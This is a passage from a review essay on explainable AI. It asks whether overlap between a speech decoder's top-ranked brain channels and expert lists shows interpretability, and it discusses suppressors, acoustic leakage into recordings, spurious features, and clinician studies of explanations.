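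In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use these results to criticize the field as a whole. They argue that people want explanations so they can check a model against medical knowledge, discover new relationships or choose treatments, and that a method that credits inputs unrelated to the target can't serve these purposes. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this. A doctor who sees age ranked near the top may wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

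They also object to using removal tests as evidence that an explanation is correct. Removing a suppressor makes predictions worse, so methods that mark it as important score better on these tests. This is a problem only if an explanation is supposed to describe the disease rather than the model, which does rely on the suppressor.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue instead that an explanation should describe the model. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output and distinguish them from the real things that the inputs measure. In their example, a model copies its first input and ignores its second, but the two are always equal in the data. A method based on the observed correlation assigns relevance to both inputs, even though the second has no effect on the output.

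The distinction Janzing and colleagues draw helps explain the disagreement, although they don't discuss suppressors. If the patient's heart beats harder, channels 1 and 2 change by the same amount and the output stays the same, so in that sense the model doesn't respond to the heartbeat. If a researcher edits only the numbers in channel 2, the output changes, so the model uses channel 2.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values, which average how much an input changes the prediction over all possible sets of other known inputs. One version ignores correlations between inputs when changing them, and the other accounts for what each input reveals about the rest. They argue that the choice between the two depends on the purpose.

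In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a model predicted whether loan applicants would default. Setting applicants' highest-ranked features to average values lowered the predicted risk much more when the ranking ignored correlations. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking that used correlations found more of the 40 because it spread credit among genes that carried similar information. They recommend being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI, and true to the data when the aim is to learn about biology.

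*Explainable AI needs formalization* also accepts that developers may want to know every input a model uses, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. For a channel selector such as EEGChaT, the right choice of channels depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding which channels to record should keep a suppressor, since dropping it would make the decoder worse, while a neuroscientist mapping speech areas should leave it out. Scoring a selector by its overlap with the neuroscientist's list could therefore penalize one that chose well for decoding.

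### Adding causal knowledge

Using the correlations in the data doesn't get rid of suppressors. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with an invented example of patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Their glucose reading $G$ is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate they ate, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it.

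Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 130. If the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, $C$, are 20, breakfast explains little of the reading, and the probability of diabetes is over 99%. If $C$ is 100, breakfast explains almost all of it, and the probability is below 0.1%. Ordinary Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. A reader could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

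The researchers' alternative, causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley), changes how the calculation treats the other inputs. When it scores carbohydrates, it treats the glucose reading as if someone had *set* it to 130, instead of observing it. A reading set from outside carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so learning what the patient ate no longer changes the probability of diabetes, and carbohydrates score zero. When it scores glucose, the method still takes breakfast into account, so the suppressor's contribution counts towards glucose, the input it corrects.

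Testing each input alone and dropping those unrelated to the target can discard useful inputs, because some are informative only in combination. Suppose the patient is saying word A when two channels have the same sign and word B when their signs differ. The word can then be identified only from both channels together. Martin and Haufe make the same point with a target that is the product of two inputs. Their example works if the inputs are 1 or −1, but not with the values of 0 and 1 that their notation implies, because each input is then informative by itself.

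The example also shows that an input can be important without being statistically associated with the target on its own. cc-Shapley would assign importance to both channels, but it requires a diagram of what causes what, which nobody has for 110 brain channels. It also has to consider every possible set of the other inputs, about 6 × 10³² sets for each of the 110 channels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, notes that most importance scores have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

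Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, offer PatternLocal, a more practical method that doesn't need a causal diagram. It approximates the model with a linear one around a single example, then calculates an activation pattern from similar examples. It compares the inputs with the approximation's output, because using the true label would explain the task instead of the model. In a test with two inputs that are informative only together and a third that is a suppressor, it gave the suppressor a score of almost zero. But it needs enough similar examples, which may be hard to find among a patient's 2,400 or so training recordings.

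### The right input for the wrong reason

When a faulty cable leaks the patient's voice into a channel in the visual cortex, a neurologist can see that something is wrong. If the voice leaks into a channel in a speech area, the channel's high rank looks like a success because the channel is already on the expert's list.

In *Observation and assessment of acoustic contamination of electrophysiological brain signals*, Roussel and colleagues (2020) screened recordings from five research centres and found that sound had leaked into recordings at three of them. Their evidence suggests that sound waves shake the cables and connectors, which turn the vibration into electrical noise. The frequencies of the voice overlap with the high-gamma band, a range of fast brain activity (roughly 70 to 150 cycles a second) that speech decoders often use. High-gamma activity made the sound of the speech much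 easier to decode in one badly contaminated recording, but helped very little in a recording without significant contamination.

The patients in the Du-IN dataset read words aloud, so sound may have leaked into their recordings, as it can in any recording made during speech. This is a possibility, not a finding about Du-IN or EEGChaT. Bipolar referencing might remove only part of the leaked sound. *A supervised data-driven spatial filter denoising method for speech artifacts* reports that traditional referencing methods risk degrading signal quality, and proposes a filter fitted to the recordings instead.

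A decoder that relied on leaked sound could pass all the tests described so far. A channel carrying that sound would raise the overlap, removing the channel would lower the accuracy, and a new classifier trained on it would do well on recordings from the same equipment. But the decoder would fail for people who can't speak aloud, who are the most likely to need a speech decoder.

Researchers can test whether sound leaked into the brain signal if they also have a microphone recording. *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* describes a test, based on the method of Roussel and colleagues, that correlates the strength of each frequency in the audio with the strength of each frequency in each electrode's signal. Leaked sound should produce unusually high correlations where the frequencies match, so the test compares those correlations with 10,000 shuffled versions.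 An article from Mass General Hospital also suggests using vibration sensors and recordings from blank pins, which should contain no brain activity.

*Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* reports no significant decoding of words from channels in a comparison region called S1. The researchers reasoned that a leak would probably have made words decodable from every channel. This is useful evidence, but a leak may affect only a few channels. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* describes a decoder for a person with the motor neurone disease ALS. In that study, researchers found that one channel was probably contaminated on three recording days, and they replaced its high-gamma readings with the average of its neighbours' readings.

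The unwanted signal can also come from the brain. The sensorimotor cortex, which controls the movements of speech, also becomes active when people hear speech. *Don't put words in my mouth* found that decoders trained to detect a person's own speech can respond when that person is only listening. People also hear themselves when they read aloud, so a decoder could use a channel in the right area because that channel responds to the sound of the patient's voice. That response would be missing in a patient who can't speak aloud.

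A similar problem occurs with medical images. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on models that relied on chest tubes instead of signs of disease. Doctors use these tubes to drain air from around a collapsed lung, so the tube usually lies in or near the area that a radiologist would outline. If a model focuses on the tube, its focus can overlap heavily with the outline, but the model may miss a collapsed lung in patients who haven't been treated yet.

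A detailed importance map might show the shape of the tube, but that wouldn't prove the model used it. Clark and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark. In one version, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. The model used it, because its area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both. In other versions, the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs in the training pictures, or missing from them.

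Five popular explanation methods highlighted the watermark in all three versions. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while the watermark's usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The methods mostly responded to conspicuous shapes, much as a simple edge detector does. Clark and colleagues didn't test attention weights, but a chest tube is conspicuous too, so researchers should test the model on images with and without one.

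### Telling a discovery from an artefact

A highly ranked channel that isn't on the expert's list may also be a discovery. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that experts can reject a correct explanation because the model uses a pattern nobody knew about. But suppressors and leaked sound produce the same disagreement with the expert's list.

A simple first test is to train a classifier on the unexpected channel alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the channel contains information about the target and isn't just a suppressor, although that information could still be leaked sound. If the classifier does no better than chance but adding the channel to others improves the decoder, the channel may be a suppressor or may be informative only in combination with other channels. It could help to test whether the channel still improves the decoder when all the other inputs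 come from outside the speech areas, since a suppressor works by removing noise from an informative channel.

Timing can help rule out a leak. *High‐density intracranial recordings reveal a distinct site in anterior dorsal precentral cortex* found that activity at an unexpected site, in an area better known for movement, tracked the speech in a film. The researchers gave three reasons to think this wasn't leaked sound. The correlation between the activity and the speech varied a lot between parts of the film, although there was sound throughout. It was significant only with a delay, of up to 300 milliseconds. It also appeared at lower frequencies than the contamination Roussel and colleagues had reported. The delay is probably the most convincing reason, because sound that shakes a cable should appear in the recording almost at once.

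Silent speech is an even better test. In the study of the supramarginal gyrus, researchers decoded words that two participants said only in their heads, when the equipment picked up no sound. Du-IN selected a channel in this region for patient 10. The silent-speech result makes it more plausible that this channel carries information about words but doesn't confirm it, especially since Du-IN decoded so poorly for that patient.

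A discovery should also appear in other patients, preferably at a hospital with different equipment, and researchers should choose the region and the test in advance. They can combine the tests. *Direct speech reconstruction from sensorimotor brain activity with optimized deep learning models* silenced each electrode in turn to measure its contribution and separately checked the recordings for leaked sound.

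### Combining overlap with dependence

The next step depends on both the overlap and the evidence that the model uses its top-ranked inputs. In the table below, overlap is high if it clearly exceeds a strict baseline, such as random channels from the right electrode. Dependence is shown if removing or swapping the top inputs changes the output clearly more than doing the same to random inputs from the same electrode. EEGChaT has no results yet for either comparison.

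| Overlap | Dependence | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Shown | The model uses the signal the expert had in mind, or something else in the same place, such as leaked sound or a chest tube | Change only the expected signal, check for leaks, and test on silent speech or untreated patients |
| High | Not shown | Nobody has tested it, other inputs can replace the top ones, or the ranking follows something conspicuous that the model ignores | Remove the top inputs together with their likely substitutes, or swap them with those from another recording |
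| Low | Shown | The extra inputs are suppressors, artefacts or discoveries, or the expert's list is incomplete | Test each extra input alone and with others, check for leaks, then repeat the study in new patients |
| Low | Not shown | The ranking is poor, the model has learned little, or the information is spread over many inputs | Check the model's accuracy, compare rankings from several training runs, and try another ranking method |

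## Using agreement to train models, find errors and inform clinicians

Researchers can reward a model during training when its attention matches an expert's list, instead of checking for a match afterward. Some use mismatches to look for faults in a model, and others study what happens when doctors see the model's explanations.

### Training on expert annotations

Training normally adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. To bring the attention closer to an expert's choices, researchers can add a penalty:

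$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{expert}}, \qquad L_{\text{expert}} = -\sum_i r_i \ln a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the model's attention weight on input $i$. The expert's weights $r_i$ are equal for the inputs the expert marked, zero for the rest, and sum to one. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose an expert marks channels A and B out of four, and training can lead to either of two models:

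| | Attention on A, B, C, D | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total with λ = 0.01 | Total with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.523 | 0.730 |
| Model 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.609 | 0.692 |

With the smaller $\lambda$, training favours model 1, which predicts better. With the larger one, it favours model 2, which agrees with the expert.

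A model can reduce the penalty without changing what it relies on. Pruthi and colleagues' models still used gendered words after a penalty had driven attention away from those words. Something similar could happen by accident with chest X-rays. Because earlier layers mix information between patches, a model could attend only to the lung and still detect a chest tube elsewhere in the image.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, kept explanations out of the loss for a related reason: they didn't want to teach a model to adjust its explanations. They used texts in which people had marked the words that justify the label. Alongside the normal training on full texts, they trained the classifier to give the correct label a higher score for the marked words than for random words from the same text.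 With two random selections, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{marked}} = -\ln\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

where $s$ is the label's score for the marked words, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are its scores for the random ones. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. Raising the first score to 4 reduces it to 0.07.

They tested three classifiers on three datasets (hate speech, tweets and film reviews), varying the balance between the two losses. They measured plausibility on a scale from 0 to 100 by comparing importance scores from LIME with the marked words. In the nine models they selected, plausibility rose by 0.4 to 7.0 points. Accuracy changed by less than one point in eight of them. The ninth, a simple word-frequency classifier for hate speech, gained 7.0 points of plausibility but lost 9.4 points of accuracy.

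Most gains in plausibility were small, with a median of 0.85 points. Resck and colleagues also selected the nine models based on their test results, which probably makes the trade-off look better than it is. On the other hand, they trained only the final layer of the language models, so most of each network couldn't adapt to the annotations.

They also compared their method with BERT-HateXplain, a hate-speech classifier trained with a penalty on its attention weights. Their own model had slightly higher plausibility (73.0 against 72.0) and slightly lower accuracy (66.5% against 67.5%). Removing the top-ranked words had more effect on BERT-HateXplain, with a comprehensiveness of 0.53 against 0.40. The attention penalty didn't obviously make explanations less faithful, but these explanations came from LIME, so the comparison didn't test whether the attention weights themselves were faithful.

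When a model has been trained to match expert annotations, high overlap with those same annotations mainly shows that the training worked. Held-out annotated cases are a better test because the model can't have memorised them. Ideally, experts at another hospital would annotate these cases, since the model may have learned the original experts' habits.

A speech decoder for one patient needs a different test, since the expert's list is the same for every recording. A researcher could use the expert's choices on half of the electrodes for training, then check whether the model also ranks the expert's channels highly on the other half. The penalty would have to compare only channels in the first half, because otherwise it would treat every channel in the second half as unmarked and push its weight down.

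### Finding errors

Wang and Wang argue that when an explanation conflicts with prior knowledge, researchers should attribute the fault to the model, and that the purpose of explanations is to reveal such conflicts. This assumes that the explanation is faithful. If it is, researchers can inspect the cases with low overlap first.

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, developed a systematic way to do this. For each case they calculate the Jaccard index, recall and precision of the model's highlights against the expert's marked area. They combine these scores with whether the prediction was right, which gives eight patterns. Their examples come from an image classifier:

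| Model's highlights | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the marked area | A trailer truck, recognised from almost the whole vehicle | A moped, classified as a motor scooter |
| Only part of the marked area | A tractor, recognised from its tyre | A shopping cart with two dogs in it, classified as a whippet |
| The marked area and its surroundings | A streetcar, recognised partly from the tracks | A trailer truck beside a field, classified as a harvester |
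| Mostly outside the marked area | A snowmobile, recognised from a helmet | A moped near a church, classified as a church |

The correct predictions in the bottom row are especially useful to inspect because accuracy alone does not reveal them. An annotator's mistake or a vague label can also cause the mismatch. For instance, a moped and a motor scooter are hard to tell apart.

Boggust and colleagues spent half an hour with a dermatologist reviewing the patterns for a model that classifies skin lesions as cancerous or benign. In some images, the model had recognised benign lesions from artefacts that appeared only in the benign images. After seeing how many cases relied on the background, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." But the dermatologist was intrigued by cases where the model used the skin around a cancerous lesion, because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible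 edge.

In a second session, a machine-learning researcher examined a model that rates beer reviews. The researcher found that the model relied on general words of praise such as "beautiful", and noticed incomplete annotations for the first time. These sessions show that sorting cases by overlap can be useful, but each involved one person and had no comparison group. The dermatologist might also have found the artefacts by looking through random images, though perhaps not as quickly.

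Researchers can easily test whether low overlap helps to find wrong predictions. If 10% of all predictions are wrong, but 30% of those with the lowest overlap are wrong, inspecting the low-overlap cases first finds errors three times as fast as picking cases at random. This won't always help, because in the CineECG study by Dobiczek and colleagues, overlap was *higher* when the network's diagnosis was wrong. The method also requires an expert to mark every case, so it is better suited to developing a model than to daily use in a hospital.

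When experts haven't marked individual cases, a general list of relevant inputs can still reveal problems. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor. A doctor would understand why, but the predictions could become unreliable if the hospital changed how it arranged such visits. Checking the model's strongest predictors against a list of physiological risk factors would have exposed the problem.

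### Whether people notice spurious inputs

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people discover that a model relies on something irrelevant. They trained models on hand and knee X-rays and on pictures of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then confirmed that the models relied on the added feature, requiring that adding it to new images change the prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time.

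They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation, which included importance maps and concept activation. Concept activation measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other.

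None of the explanations helped people detect the problem without the warning, and only concept activation helped with it, when the signal was visible. Adebayo and colleagues also found that importance maps can falsely suggest that a normal model relies on the giveaway, much as Clark and colleagues found with watermarks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal spurious signals that nobody suspected.

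An expert's marks might help a researcher find unsuspected signals, because the researcher can search for highlights outside the marked area without knowing in advance what is there. Some of these highlights will be false alarms, so the researcher should then remove the suspicious feature and check whether the predictions change.

### What happens when clinicians see explanations

Clinicians usually see an explanation next to a prediction and must decide whether to believe the prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. They first assessed two cases without AI, then three with predictions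 from a normal model and three with predictions from models the researchers had deliberately biased. A randomly chosen half of the participants also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
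| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so they would have overlapped very little with a radiologist's outline of the lungs. Many clinicians apparently didn't use this mismatch to reject the prediction, even though it was visible on the screen.

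The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points would be less than two thirds of the loss.

Later evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Three studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to do worse when the AI was wrong. Two others found that explanations of wrong advice reduced trust in the AI.

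Experience may explain some of the variation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises dermatology experiments in which lay people given explanations tended to rely too much on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

The design of a study also matters. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw heatmaps. But they always read the scans without heatmaps first, so seeing each scan a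 second time may partly explain the improvement.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) is the study most relevant to EEGChaT. Eight sleep specialists used an AI to help them find brief awakenings in overnight recordings. One version of the system showed the ten channels that mattered most to each prediction. When the specialists used this version to check scores they had already made, their median performance at identifying individual events was about 30% better than with the version that gave no explanation.

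This is encouraging, but the more transparent version also displayed the AI's confidence, so the channels may not have caused the improvement. Kraft and colleagues also measured performance against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so specialists could have scored better simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

Clinicians' reports of their own trust aren't conclusive either. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), radiologists complained of vague and misplaced highlights in scans of muscle disease, and all seven distrusted the model or tended to. But Kraft and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice and followed it anyway. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% thought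 it important for AI to explain its diagnoses, and that half of the participants trusted false ones.

### Whether plausibility should be a goal

These results matter for a dispute about whether researchers should try to make explanations plausible. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that they shouldn't, because users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right. They call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue", especially when the model is wrong.

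They give an invented example of a system that selects words from a film review and then classifies the review from those words alone. The review is positive about a film on the history of Iran, but its author is "disappointed" that the film is so short. The system has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. If researchers train the part that selects words to choose them as people would, it can classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed". The explanation then looks like an innocent misreading and hides the prejudice.

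*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) adds a mathematical argument. Suppose an AI is right with probability $A$ and a doctor working alone with probability $H$. The doctor accepts a fraction $q_1$ of the AI's correct answers and $q_0$ of its wrong ones, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. In a simplified version, where the doctor is equally accurate on every kind of case, their combined accuracy is

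$$T = A q_1 + H\left(1 - A q_1 - (1-A) q_0\right)$$

If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal, and $T$ is a weighted average of $A$ and $H$. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a doctor who is right 80% of the time and an acceptance rate of 70%, $T$ is 87%. Making all the explanations more convincing can raise $T$ to at most 90%, the AI's accuracy without the doctor. But if the doctor accepts 95% of the AI's correct answers and only 40% of its wrong ones, $T$ rises to 93.9%.

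The argument assumes that acceptance depends only on how convincing the explanation is, but a doctor who relies on the AI mainly in cases they find difficult could outperform both. Still, the argument gives researchers a good reason to check whether explanations are more plausible when the prediction is right. If they are equally plausible when the prediction is wrong, showing them can mislead people.

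On the other side, Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that users can't make sense of an explanation that conflicts with their intuition. They therefore consider plausibility necessary for understanding, though they also require explanations to be faithful. Resck and colleagues respond to the ethical objection by pointing out that they change how the model makes decisions, not the explanation method.

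Users need explanations in terms they know, but the content doesn't have to match what they expect. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of a classifier that recognises a bee from the flower it is sitting on. A heatmap captioned "flower" is easy to understand, even though a flower is a poor reason to call something a bee. Pinto and Paquette themselves say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model. A user could hardly spot that fault without understanding the explanation.

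The reply from Resck and colleagues is stronger. Training a model to use better evidence is reasonable, and a faithful explanation will then become more plausible by itself. Adjusting only the explanation is much harder to defend. A penalty on attention weights could do either, because the weights are part of the model and also serve as the explanation people see. Researchers who use such a penalty should therefore test whether it has changed how the model depends on its inputs as well as its attention.

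### Wording the claim

The evidence a paper has determines how strong a sentence it can justify. These examples are for a speech decoder, with letters for the results a researcher would fill in:

| Evidence | A justified sentence |
|---|---|
| Overlap only | "On average, X of the model's ten highest-ranked channels were also on a list that two neurologists made from brain scans." |
| Overlap above strict baselines | "The model's top ten channels matched the neurologists' list better than random channels from the same electrodes did (X shared channels against Y)." |
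| The same, plus intervention tests | "Replacing the top ten channels also lowered accuracy by X points, compared with Y for random channels from the same electrodes, so the decoder depends on channels that the neurologists largely agreed were relevant." |

Even the last sentence doesn't claim that the decoder uses speech-related brain activity, because leaked sound could produce the same results.

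Wang and colleagues' evidence for "a certain level of interpretability" falls between the first two rows of the table, because EEGChaT's overlap is well above that of random channels but they didn't compare it with the stricter baseline. If their reference list was Du-IN's, they could have written:

On average, 6.8 of EEGChaT's ten highest-weighted channels were also in a list of ten from Du-IN, a network trained on the same recordings (mean Jaccard index 0.53). Ten channels chosen at random would share about 0.9 with that list. A new classifier identified 33.95% of words using EEGChaT's channels, 39.69% using Du-IN's and 19.87% using all channels. EEGChaT can therefore find channels useful for decoding. We did not test whether it can identify the best channels on an electrode, or whether the trained decoder depends on the channels it ranks highly.
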